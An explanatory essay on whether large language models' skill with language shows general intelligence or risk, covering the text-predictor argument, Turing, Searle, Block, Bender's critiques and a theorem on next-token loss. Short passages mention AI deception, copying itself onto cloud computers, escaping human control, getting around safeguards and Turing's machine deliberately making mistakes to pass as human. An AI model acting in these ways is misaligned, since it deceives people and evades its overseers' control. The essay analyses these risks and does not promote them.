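# Whether skill with language shows general intelligence and risk in large language models

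## What the question means and how language models work

A large language model is a neural network, a program that learns from examples. It assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People use them to draft letters, answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Researchers and the public disagree about whether these systems are intelligent and whether they are dangerous, and much of the disagreement is about what their skill with language shows.

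What a model can say, what it can do and what harm could follow are separate questions. Some people confuse them when they conclude that a model cannot be intelligent and must be harmless because it only predicts text, as do others who conclude that it thinks well because it speaks well.

The view that language models are harmless because they only predict words has appeared regularly in the press. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. TechTalks' *Does artificial intelligence threaten human extinction?* (2023) called it "ludicrous" to put a model that predicts the next word on that level. An opinion piece in China Daily (2026) dismissed fears of runaway AI on similar grounds, saying that the "doomers" seem not to understand how models learn from sequences of words. In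 The Atlantic in 2025, Tyler Austin Harper described the systems as "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". The journalist Kelsey Piper quotes that line in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) and explains that it appeals to readers because, if it were the whole truth, they could dismiss both the industry's promises and the warnings.

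People's sentences usually reflect their knowledge, reasoning and goals, so listeners treat speech as evidence of thought. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) call this inference the "good at language -> good at thought" fallacy in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*. People made the same mistake long before large language models existed, crediting even Eliza, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s, with intelligence and intentions.

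### The text-predictor argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument from prediction to harmlessness has five steps:

1. Developers train a language model to predict the next token of a text, a token being a word or part of a word.
2. So the finished system does nothing except predict text.
3. A system that does nothing except predict text does not understand what the text is about and cannot tell what is true.
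4. A system without understanding has no goals and cannot carry out a plan.
5. A system that cannot carry out a plan poses little risk.

Hardly anyone disputes Step 1 as an account of how training begins, but each later step needs its own support. The AI researcher Walid Saba offers some for the last three in *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?* He argues that to cause harm, an entity must devise a plan with subgoals. Before moving to the next subgoal, it must know that it has achieved the current one, which requires knowing what has become true. Saba argues that a "passive statistical mesh" cannot determine this and that it lacks the beliefs, desires and intentions that any decision to do harm requires.

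Saba concludes only that language models "on their own" are harmless. Saba excludes harm that people do by misusing a thing, as they might misuse a knife or nuclear energy, and grants that people who trust false output can come to harm. Refuting one step of the argument would not show that language models are harmful on their own. A system might understand a good deal and have no means of acting on it, or understand nothing and still do damage.

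### How a language model produces text

The network takes a sequence of tokens x₁ to xₜ and computes the probability p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A separate rule then picks one. It may always take the most likely token or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, describes this procedure for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model with 96 layers and 175 billion adjustable numbers, or weights.

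The weights get their values in pretraining. The network receives a passage, assigns a probability to each possible next token, and receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty. The penalty depends only on the probabilities, not on how the network computes them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence written for governments, developers of leading models spend weeks or months on this stage, using billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

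Training a model only to predict text produces a base model, which makes a poor assistant. Piper installed GPT-2, a small, old base model, and asked it who was president in 1880. It continued the text with an invented political biography in the style of a history textbook. When told to answer in iambic pentameter, it treated the instruction as more text to continue. GPT-2 is also a weak model, so comparing it with a current product exaggerates what later training adds. But its responses illustrate pure text prediction, since a question in a document is often followed by something other than its answer.

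Post-training turns a base model into one that responds to instructions. Developers first train the model further on examples of instructions paired with good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. The *International AI Safety Report* attributes a growing share of the improvement since January 2025 to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use, much of which models use to work through a problem in written steps before answering.

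Piper writes that current products are "not, in fact, simply next-token predictors". One reader replied beneath the column that they are, at every stage, because fine-tuning only shifts the probabilities and nearly all the information was already in the base model. The two are talking about different things. The output is still a set of probabilities over next tokens, as the reader says, but post-training has pushed those probabilities towards text that raters preferred or that passed a test, so they no longer estimate what would come next in a sample of the internet. The word "predictor" fits the form of the output but no longer describes what the training selects for, so Step 2 does not follow from Step 1 without further argument.

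### From a request to an action

An agent is a language model run in a loop, where its output triggers actions and the results return to it as input. Piper gives an everyday example in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was helping to modify a video game when the game crashed. Piper typed that it had crashed when the player left the caves and that a screenshot of the error was on the desktop. The agent found the newest screenshot, read the error message, explained the fault and changed the code. Piper played the game through again, and it worked.

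A run of this kind works roughly as follows. Software around the model, which developers call scaffolding, converts the request into tokens and places them in the model's input, along with standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model then produces a tool call, a short text in a fixed format, such as a command to list the files on the desktop. The scaffolding recognises the format, runs the command on the model's behalf and adds the list of files to the input. The model runs again on the longer input and produces a command to open the latest screenshot. Once the scaffolding has added the error message from the screenshot to the input, the model produces commands to read the relevant code and edit it. When an output contains no tool call, the scaffolding displays it to the user as the reply.

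This bears directly on Saba's argument about plans. Saba's predictor is passive and has no way of finding out whether it has achieved a subgoal. An agent gets that information as text, because the file is there or it isn't, and the edited program runs or fails. One can go on denying that the model *knows* the result, if knowing requires a mental state. Its next action depends on the result all the same. (In Piper's case the last check was a human one, since Piper played the game. An agent with permission to run a program's tests can do much of that checking itself.)

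### Four distinctions

The psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, traces many of the popular slogans about these systems to four distinctions that their users overlook. "Stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 critique of large models, is among the slogans that in Lin's view outgrew their original scope. The distinctions separate:

- the pretraining objective from the deployed system;
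- the probabilities a model has learned from any one sample drawn from them;
- information in the weights from information in the current input and in outside storage;
- competence at tasks from agency.

The middle two are mostly useful for avoiding hasty generalisation. One foolish answer is a single sample under one setting of the selection rule, and a chatbot that recalls last week's conversation can usually do so because a stored record was put back into its input. The other two matter more here.

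The move from Step 1 to Step 2 confuses the training objective with the deployed system. Lin's clearest counterexample is GeneGPT, which gave a language model, Codex, access to public genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) of genomics questions, while models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Results also depend on how people work with a model. In a 2024 randomised trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. In a later trial, the doctor and the model assessed each case separately, and the doctor then received a synthesis of the two assessments. Doctors' accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% with conventional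 resources. Lin concludes that claims about capability or risk should specify the whole system, including its tools and settings.

Two other replies make the same point. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, imagines one model that answers well about baseball history but badly about whisking an egg, and another built for baking. Both predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain why their strengths differ. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares models with brains. Evolution selected brains for reproduction, and they learn partly by predicting what the senses will deliver next, yet a monk can take a vow of celibacy and a child can learn to add. The analogy shows that a simple objective does not imply a simple mind, but it is not evidence that any particular model has acquired what a brain has.

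Competence is success at tasks, while agency, in the full sense, involves beliefs, desires and intentions. Lin grants current models considerable competence but denies that they have a unified set of beliefs or intentions. Many who share Step 4's suspicion of machine minds would welcome that denial, but Lin does not go on to Step 5. Lin notes that next-token prediction can work as a "decision-making controller" in a tool-using loop, and that treating models as mere parrots understates the risks from unreliability, scale and misuse. The *International AI Safety Report* similarly lists capabilities that could help a system escape human control. It defines deception, for example, as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, without assuming anything about consciousness. The main question for Steps 4 and 5 is therefore whether carrying out a harmful plan requires the kind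 of mind Saba describes, or only enough competence at each successive part of the plan.

### Skill with language and general intelligence

"Good at language" covers two abilities. Mahowald and colleagues define formal linguistic competence as knowledge of a language's rules and regularities. A speaker with this competence says "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", matching the verb to "dogs" rather than the nearer "bedroom", and knows that "a days" is wrong but "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language in the world: to reason, describe what one sees, make a request, or flatter. They base the distinction on evidence that separate parts of the human brain support the two abilities. In 2024, they judged that models were close to human level in formal competence in English but still patchy in functional competence. Passing every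 test of grammar would therefore not settle whether a model is intelligent.

General intelligence has no agreed definition, and the definition chosen affects whether skill with language counts as evidence of it. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) drew on the common features of psychologists' definitions to define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They formally describe an agent as a function that takes the history of its observations, rewards and actions and returns its next action. Their example is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time; if they are biased, an intelligent player notices after some rounds and changes the guess. A language model run in a loop fits this description, with text as both the history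 and the action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a similar, shorter phrase, the "ability to accomplish goals".

The *International AI Safety Report* defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a system that equals or surpasses people on "all or almost all cognitive tasks", which it treats "as distinct from physical tasks". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) deliberately excludes motor skill and touch to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". It compares AI systems with a well-educated adult in ten equally weighted areas, one of which is reading and writing. GPT-5 received full marks in that area in 2025 and zero for storing new long-term memories.

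Definitions of general intelligence differ on how much physical ability matters. If a system can prove theorems and repair software but cannot load a dishwasher, that failure is irrelevant under the cognitive definitions. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, loading a dishwasher counts, but only as one kind of environment among very many; they do not tie intelligence to particular senses or hardware, and they explicitly want a measure that covers disembodied chatbots. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) records a definition common in expert surveys that demands more physical ability. It requires a system to match an ordinary person's performance in most occupations, which would seem to include nursing and plumbing. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to all human-centred standards, arguing that the tasks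 people happen to do are too small a set to be called "general". Someone who calls a model unintelligent because it has no body may therefore be choosing a definition rather than stating a new fact about the model.

### What makes a system risky

The *International AI Safety Report* defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Intelligence, meaning what a system can do, is one of four factors in risk. The others are what the system tends to do, what it can reach, and who uses it and for what. Reach includes channels such as an internet connection, authority to run code or make payments, and the importance of the systems it can access, such as a power grid. A model with access to cloud computers has chances to copy itself that the same model lacks as a customer service chatbot.

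AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, was clever but posed little risk. Its 37th move in one game was highly effective and so unusual that a professional would almost never have played it. But AlphaGo could only play Go, so a malicious user could have done nothing worse with it than cheat at the game.

Air Canada's customer chatbot, a much simpler system, gave a passenger wrong information. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline liable and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot might be separately responsible. The harm was small, but it required only that the airline put the chatbot where customers would rely on its answers. The chatbot didn't need a plan, a goal or any understanding of air fares.

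## Philosophical arguments about what conversation can prove

Air Canada's chatbot cost a passenger money without understanding air fares. It is a much older question whether a machine could converse well on any subject and still understand nothing. In *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes imagined machines that looked and moved like people, and described two ways to tell them apart from people. First, he argued, a machine might speak when touched, and even cry out that it was hurt, but it could not arrange words to answer whatever was said in its presence, as even the dullest person can. Second, however well it did some things, it would fail at others, because it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge.

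Descartes based both tests on a claim about machines. He wrote that reason is a "universal instrument" that can be used in every situation, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. He argued that no machine could contain enough arrangements for everything that happens in life, so anything that replies sensibly to whatever it hears must have reason. He took the flexible use of words or other signs as evidence of reason. He therefore denied reason to magpies and parrots, which pronounce words without showing that they understand them, and pointed out that people born deaf invent signs of their own.

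Computers refute Descartes' claim about machinery, because a computer with a stored program uses the same parts for every task and changes only its instructions. The mathematician Alan Turing calculated that the number of possible states of the computer at Manchester in 1950, which had room for about 165,000 binary digits, was itself about 50,000 digits long. Even a modest machine can therefore behave in more ways than anyone could list. This removes Descartes' reason for thinking that machines must fail his test, but it does not refute the test itself.

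### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer with about 10⁹ bits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

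Turing defended the imitation game by comparing machines with other people. Nobody can observe another person's thoughts, so anyone who demands such access before accepting that a machine thinks should, to be consistent, demand it of people too, and would then be certain only of their own mind. In practice, people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Examiners also question students aloud to find out whether they understand a subject or have learned it "parrot fashion". Turing imagined questioning a machine about a sonnet it had written. Asked why the sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a spring day, the machine answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. It accepts that "a winter's day" would scan, but says nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that anyone would dismiss a machine as a mere recording if it could keep giving answers like these.

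Winning Turing's imitation game is better evidence that a machine can think than losing is evidence that it can't. Turing granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what a person does, and such a machine could lose. Winning depends partly on resembling a person, including in making mistakes. Turing expected a machine to make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, and in one of his sample dialogues the witness takes 30 seconds to add two numbers and gives an answer that is 100 too low.

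### Searle's room and Block's table

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle used a thought experiment to ask whether a computer that answers questions fluently must understand them. He imagined someone who cannot read Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules for answering one string of characters with another. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rules and passes out fluent answers without understanding a word. Searle argued that a computer running a program does only what the person in the room does, so running a program is not enough for understanding. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes this conclusion as the claim that syntax is not sufficient for semantics.

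The best-known reply to Searle is that any understanding would belong to the whole system of person, rule book and notes, in which the person is only one component, like a processor in a computer. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules, do all the work in their head and still not understand Chinese. Most readers share that intuition when they picture a short list of rules. The intuition is less reliable for a rule book that can deal with any question a Chinese speaker might ask, because nobody has memorised anything like it or could report what doing so was like.

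In 1981 Ned Block, another philosopher, imagined a machine without even rules for composing replies. Programmers would write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. The machine would search the list for a conversation that starts the same way as the current one, then print the next line. It would pass an hour-long test, but a programmer would have thought of every clever reply it gave. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

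Block accepted that nobody could build the table. If a speaker has only ten sensible choices for each word, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible conversations of a hundred words, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. But his argument is about what the word "intelligent" means, so the machine only has to be conceivable.

### Whether words can get their meaning from other words

Searle's Chinese room argument leaves open what symbols need to have meaning, a question known as the symbol-grounding problem. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system that defines symbols only by other symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads to more words the learner doesn't know. Harnad concluded that some symbols must connect to something outside language, such as perception or action.

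Van Duijn and colleagues collect several replies. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill hold that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts, which a system can learn from text. "Prime number" and "justice" would be hard to explain in any other way, though the reply is less convincing for "red" or "hot". Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen point out that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy, or to the long-dead mathematician Peano, without having perceived them, because they belong to a community that has used the names. A model trained on that community's writing might refer to things in the same way. Ellie Pavlick proposes examining whether models' internal representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to supply, instead of arguing from thought experiments.

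Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied Harnad's worry to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually impersonates one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander asks for help fighting off a bear, it has nothing useful to offer because it has never encountered the things the words stand for. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, however large it becomes.

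Unlike Searle's room, which never gives a bad answer, the octopus fails in a way that people can test for. The octopus lacks contact with the world, but it has also read only the chat of two people, who had apparently never discussed bears, so either limitation could explain its failure. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about bears, sticks and self-defence. If it gives good advice, Bender and Koller can still deny that it understands, but they can no longer cite its failure as evidence.

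Agents weaken the octopus story further. An agent that deletes a file and then cannot open it gets feedback on its use of the words "delete" and "file", which the octopus never got. Van Duijn and colleagues accept this as the kind of link between perception and action that the sceptics asked for, but they add that the feedback mostly arrives as more text, that it changes the model's weights only if developers use it in further training, and that nothing physical is at stake for the model. They know of no study of whether acting changes a model's representations. Specialists also disagree about whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. In a 2022 survey of researchers in language processing, about half agreed that it could.

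### What the "stochastic parrots" paper argued

Bender wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell in 2021. Following from the octopus thought experiment, the paper describes a language model as a system that joins linguistic forms according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning. It warned about such models partly because they lack understanding, but sceptics often use the phrase "stochastic parrot" to suggest that there is little to worry about.

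It first argues that training ever larger models uses a great deal of energy and money, and that the people who suffer most from environmental damage are often those least likely to benefit from the models. It then argues that text from the web over-represents some groups and their views, so a larger collection is not automatically more diverse. Developers who gather more text than they can document cannot know what prejudices it contains, and a model trained on it can reproduce them.

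"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that people interpret fluent text as the work of someone who means it, even when nobody does. A reader may then accept a stereotype or a falsehood as a considered statement. Someone reading a fluent mistranslation has no sign that anything is wrong. Extremists could generate propaganda in bulk, and a model may reveal personal details from its training text. The paper also warned that high benchmark scores could draw researchers away from work on real language understanding. It recommended that developers weigh the costs before they build, choose and document their data with care, and consider who might be hurt.

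A machine can cause any of these harms without understanding anything, and some of them arise because it sounds as if it does understand. People who cite the paper to support the text-predictor argument reverse its conclusion.

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, accept that the description "stochastic parrot" suited early models but argue that it does not suit those that write out intermediate steps, check them and revise. Unlike a parrot, which learns nothing from its own utterances, such a model can use what it has just written to correct itself. Kempt and Lavie still deny that these models understand in a demanding sense, but they argue that a difference in kind from human speech does not imply a difference in quality. They also worry that people who think of the models as parrots will underestimate them, become more vulnerable to them and feel less need for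 regulation. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude from the experimental record that neither "stochastic parrot" nor "full understander" fits.

### The 2026 case from behaviour

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, revived Turing's argument in a comment in *Nature* in early 2026. They started from the common informal definition that a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* includes their central premise and a long discussion among philosophers. When people judge one another's intelligence, Chen and colleagues write, "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", without looking inside anyone's head. No single test settles the matter, but evidence accumulates, and they argue that the same should hold for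 machines.

Erika Johnson, in an account for the University of California, lists what they do not require: perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like way of thinking, or abilities beyond those of people. They ask for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth within each. They then sort the evidence into tiers:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
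- **Expert level:** gold-medal performance in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make.

Chen and colleagues judged that leading models had reached the first two tiers of evidence, and that demanding the third would set a standard that almost no human meets. Conversation is only the lowest tier. In a 2025 study, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time. Their case rests mostly on the models' ability to solve problems, which takes more than sounding like a person.

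Some critics object to the definition. Will Conner, a commenter at Daily Nous, suggests that general intelligence requires a system to form new goals in new situations and pursue them. Chen and colleagues had already argued that an oracle that speaks only when consulted could still be intelligent. Conner considers this too quick, since something can be intelligent in one respect and lack *general* intelligence. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the vocabulary, arguing that "artificial intelligence" covers unrelated technologies and that human "intelligence" is an ill-defined concept with roots in race science. Bender is right that a chess program and a protein-folding program are separate systems, and that calling both "AI" creates a false impression of one flexible machine. But this doesn't settle how many kinds of task a single language model can do, and we can count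 those without agreeing on what "intelligence" means.

### Like outputs from unlike processes

In Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin uses Block's table to argue against Chen and colleagues. He says that a large enough table could handle any task that a person can set and answer through a keyboard, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He thinks we are still right to infer intelligence from other people's behaviour, because we know that they are human and work much as we do. This gives us good reason to think that they produce their answers in a similar way, and we have no such knowledge about a computer. Maudlin compares this to buying fruit. A shopper can normally tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but not if the shopper knows that many people have been making convincing imitations.

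Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus make a related objection, which Marcus published at length in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. Psychologists have long known, they write, that different processes can produce similar behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from those without, and then sorted pictures they had never seen. Their success did not show that they could reason flexibly about anything else. A more recent study asked people and language models to rate the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models tended to give confident ratings, even when told outright that the matter was uncertain.

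Both examples are reasons not to draw hasty conclusions from narrow tests, but neither involves identical behaviour. The models in the news study behaved differently from people once the researchers looked at confidence as well as the final rating, and other tasks could reveal the limits of a pigeon's ability. Chen and colleagues can therefore accept both examples and ask for more varied tests. They would have to concede only if the machine's different process never affected its behaviour, and then it would be hard to say what the machine was failing to do.

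In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues that the known mechanism by which models generate text is a sufficient explanation of what they do, so there is no need to attribute intelligence to them. He sets a stricter condition for establishing general intelligence: one would have to show that the mechanism alone cannot account for the behaviour. But every computer's behaviour follows from its mechanism, so no computer could meet this condition. By the same standard, people would lose their claim to intelligence once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain. Moreover, "it generates the next token" is only a partial explanation, as Grzankowski's baseball and baking models showed. Bergen, a co-author of the *Nature* comment, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

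*The Mimicry Trap*, by the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro, proposes a test of whether scepticism is open-minded. A sceptic should name in advance a measurable result that would change their mind, and that result must also count as evidence of intelligence in a human or an animal. Vannacci's condition fails because people do not have to meet it. Maudlin's position does better. Maudlin says output alone could never be convincing, but would be more readily convinced by a silicon-based alien that had evolved, and accepts that similarity of process is relevant. Researchers can examine how a language model works inside, although it cannot acquire an evolutionary past.

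### Testing the look-up table

Block's table proves that behaviour does not logically entail intelligence. Chen and colleagues, however, claim only that behaviour is good evidence, and evidence can be good without being conclusive. In terms of probability,

odds of intelligence after the test = odds before × P(behaviour | intelligent) ÷ P(behaviour | not intelligent).

The table shows that the last probability is above zero for some conceivable machine. For a real machine, the size of that probability is what matters.

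GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, which can hold about 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each. Even if a stored reply took up only one bit, the model would have room for fewer than three trillion replies. With ten sensible choices for each word, a 13-word opening already has ten trillion versions, so a lookup table the size of GPT-3 would run out of replies within a sentence or two. A language model that responds well to a long, specific and unfamiliar request must therefore be building its reply from material that serves many requests, rather than looking up a stored one. This is close to what Descartes thought no machine could do.

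Maudlin calls the size of the table irrelevant, and adds that language models prove an unintelligent system with generally good outputs need not be larger than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. Everyone agrees that the table is unintelligent because everyone knows that people wrote its replies in advance. That reason does not apply to a system too small to store replies written in advance, so anyone who calls such a system unintelligent needs a different reason.

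Small programs can also get by, as Eliza did, on vague replies that suit almost any remark. A model may have memorised answers to common questions and rely on shortcuts for others. Van Duijn and colleagues report that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the solution was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. A general method for decoding the cipher would not depend so heavily on what the message said. Maudlin's imitation fruit analogy also applies, because developers train models on human writing. An unintelligent model is therefore more likely to sound human than an unintelligent alien that had never read any, so sounding human is weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in an alien.

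Well-designed tests can reduce these doubts. Gilestro describes bumblebees that learned to roll a ball to a target for sugar by watching another bee. When tested alone, they rolled the nearest ball instead of the more distant one they had seen the other bee move, so they were not merely copying. An equivalent test for a language model is a new and specific problem with a checkable answer, where familiar phrases and a human tone don't help. Success on many such problems is much better evidence than an hour of pleasant conversation, and the fact that one can conceive of a lookup table that would also succeed hardly weakens it.

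### Which of the arguments bear on risk

Searle and Block both imagine a machine that gives every answer correctly. If they are right, a system could produce working instructions for breaking into a hospital's network without understanding them, and its lack of understanding would not make the network safer. If the notes passed into Searle's room were readings from a power station and the notes passed out were commands to its switches, the person inside could black out a city without knowing that the city existed. Searle's conclusion might affect whether anyone should blame the room or describe it as wanting anything, but it would not reduce the damage.

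The text-predictor argument needs a different premise, that a lack of understanding will cause noticeable failures. Descartes and the octopus story both offer versions of this premise. A machine that could not cope with unfamiliar events could not continue a long plan after something unexpected happened, which would rule out some of the most serious dangers. It would still endanger people who relied on it, as the islander relied on the octopus. How far current systems fail in this way has to be tested, and an argument that predicts such failures becomes weaker as they become rarer.

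Kempt and Lavie see danger in models that combine competence with ignorance. A model without grounding or common sense can still produce plans for the real world, and one that pursues its assigned task regardless of the consequences can do harm without malice. The same ability to reason can help a user get around a model's safeguards.

A finding that models are intelligent would not show that they are dangerous. Chen and colleagues describe an oracle that is intelligent but does nothing until someone asks it a question. In their view, autonomy adds nothing to a system's intelligence but makes careful design urgent. Danks told Johnson that developers are building systems that can greatly affect the world "without being mediated through a human".

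## What a system can learn by predicting text: proofs and internal inspection

Conversation alone is a poor way to test Bender and Koller's claim that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language. But researchers can also prove theorems about what a good predictor must have learned, and they can examine the numbers inside a trained network.

### What the training loss rewards

Pretraining lowers a model's average penalty, or loss. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, write the loss of a model q on documents of n tokens as

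L(q) = −E[ (1/n) Σᵢ log q(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ].

Here q(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The sum runs over the n positions in a document, and E is the average over documents in the training text. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits. The loss on a token is 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, 2 bits if the probability was 1/4, and zero if it was 1. A two-token document with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4 therefore has a loss of 1.5 bits per token.

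The loss on ordinary text can't reach zero, because most sentences could have continued in several ways. This uncertainty sets a minimum loss, called the entropy of the text. A model's loss above this minimum, added up over a whole document, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

Suppose a document contains "17 × 24 =" and the next three tokens are the digits of 408. A model that has learned only that some three-digit number comes next must spread its probability over 900 numbers, which gives a loss of about 9.8 bits. If it has also learned how the last digits of the factors determine the last digit of the product, it can narrow the answer to the 90 numbers ending in 8, which reduces the loss to 6.5 bits. A rough estimate of the product's size gives the first digit and reduces the loss to 3.3 bits. A model that multiplies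 correctly has almost no loss.

A model could memorise the products of all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers instead of learning to multiply. Six-digit numbers form 810 billion pairs, several times the number of weights in GPT-3, while the method of long multiplication stays the same. A model can therefore lower its loss by learning the method, but the decrease may be tiny because arithmetic is rare in most text. Saving 10 bits once in a million tokens lowers the average loss by only 0.00001 bits per token, and the formula does not guarantee that training will find the method.

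### Why a good predictor must follow checkable rules

The probability of a whole document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so a perfect next-token predictor would also write perfect imitations of whole documents. Real predictors are imperfect, and one that makes only a small error at each token might still fail badly over a longer stretch. For example, a model that predicts each word from the previous two may do well one word at a time, but readers can see that its grammar is wrong when they read four or more words together.

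Cao and Vempala asked whether a model with a very low loss could still have a flaw of this kind. They imagined a tester, a program that receives the beginning of a real document and the next k tokens, which come either from the document or from the model. The tester outputs 1 if the tokens break some rule and 0 otherwise. Its advantage is the rate at which it flags the model's continuations minus the rate at which it flags real ones, averaged over positions in the text. A tester that flags 30% of the model's continuations and 10% of the real ones has an advantage of 0.2.

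A successful tester also provides a way to improve the model:

1. Divide the document into blocks of k tokens. The blocks can start at any of k positions, and the proof uses the starting position that gives the greatest improvement.
2. Multiply the model's probability for every block that the tester would flag by e^(−α), where α is the advantage. Then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
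3. With an advantage of 0.2, the multiplier is about 0.82. If the model produced flagged blocks 30% of the time, it now does so about 26% of the time.
4. Real text contains fewer flagged blocks than the model's text did, so on average the change gives real text a higher probability. The loss per token falls by at least α²/4k. For blocks of ten tokens, that is 0.001 in natural-logarithm units.

The tester is a small network, so adding it makes the model only slightly larger. This lets Cao and Vempala prove their result without finding a tester. Suppose developers train the best possible model at one size and then at a slightly larger size. If a tester had an advantage of more than ε over the smaller model, the larger one could include that tester and lower the loss by more than ε²/4k. So if the loss falls by less than that, no such tester exists.

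Even a model that guesses at random has a finite loss, so only a limited number of sizes can be followed by a drop this large. Cao and Vempala choose the first size at random from a range containing ten times that many sizes, which gives at least a 90% chance of avoiding a size followed by such a drop.

They prove that, with a probability of at least 0.9, minimising the next-token loss at just two model sizes produces a model that no tester can distinguish from the training text with an advantage greater than ε. This holds for every tester that examines k tokens at once and stays within a chosen size and running time. The required model size grows polynomially with k, the tester's size and 1/ε. It doesn't depend on the document's length, so the guarantee for each stretch of k tokens doesn't weaken as the text gets longer.

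A separate bound connects the advantage directly to the loss:

advantage ≤ √(k × KL / 2n).

If documents are 1,000 tokens long, the tester examines 10 tokens, and the KL is 0.5 in natural-logarithm units, the bound is √(10 × 0.5 / 2,000) = √0.0025 = 0.05. A tester that flags 10% of real continuations could then flag at most 15% of the model's. But a KL of 0.5 is hard to achieve because it requires an excess loss of only 0.0005 per token. If the excess were 0.1 per token, the KL would be 100 and the bound would be about 0.71, which rules out very little.

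### The limits of the theorem

Cao and Vempala give the example of training text made up of correct algebra or logical deductions that a small network can check. If training succeeds, the model must also produce correct derivations, apart from a small error rate, up to the length that the checking network can examine. More generally, when real text follows a rule that a small program can check, a model that regularly breaks the rule has not reached the lowest possible loss. This counts against the view that a predictor can learn only which words tend to appear together.

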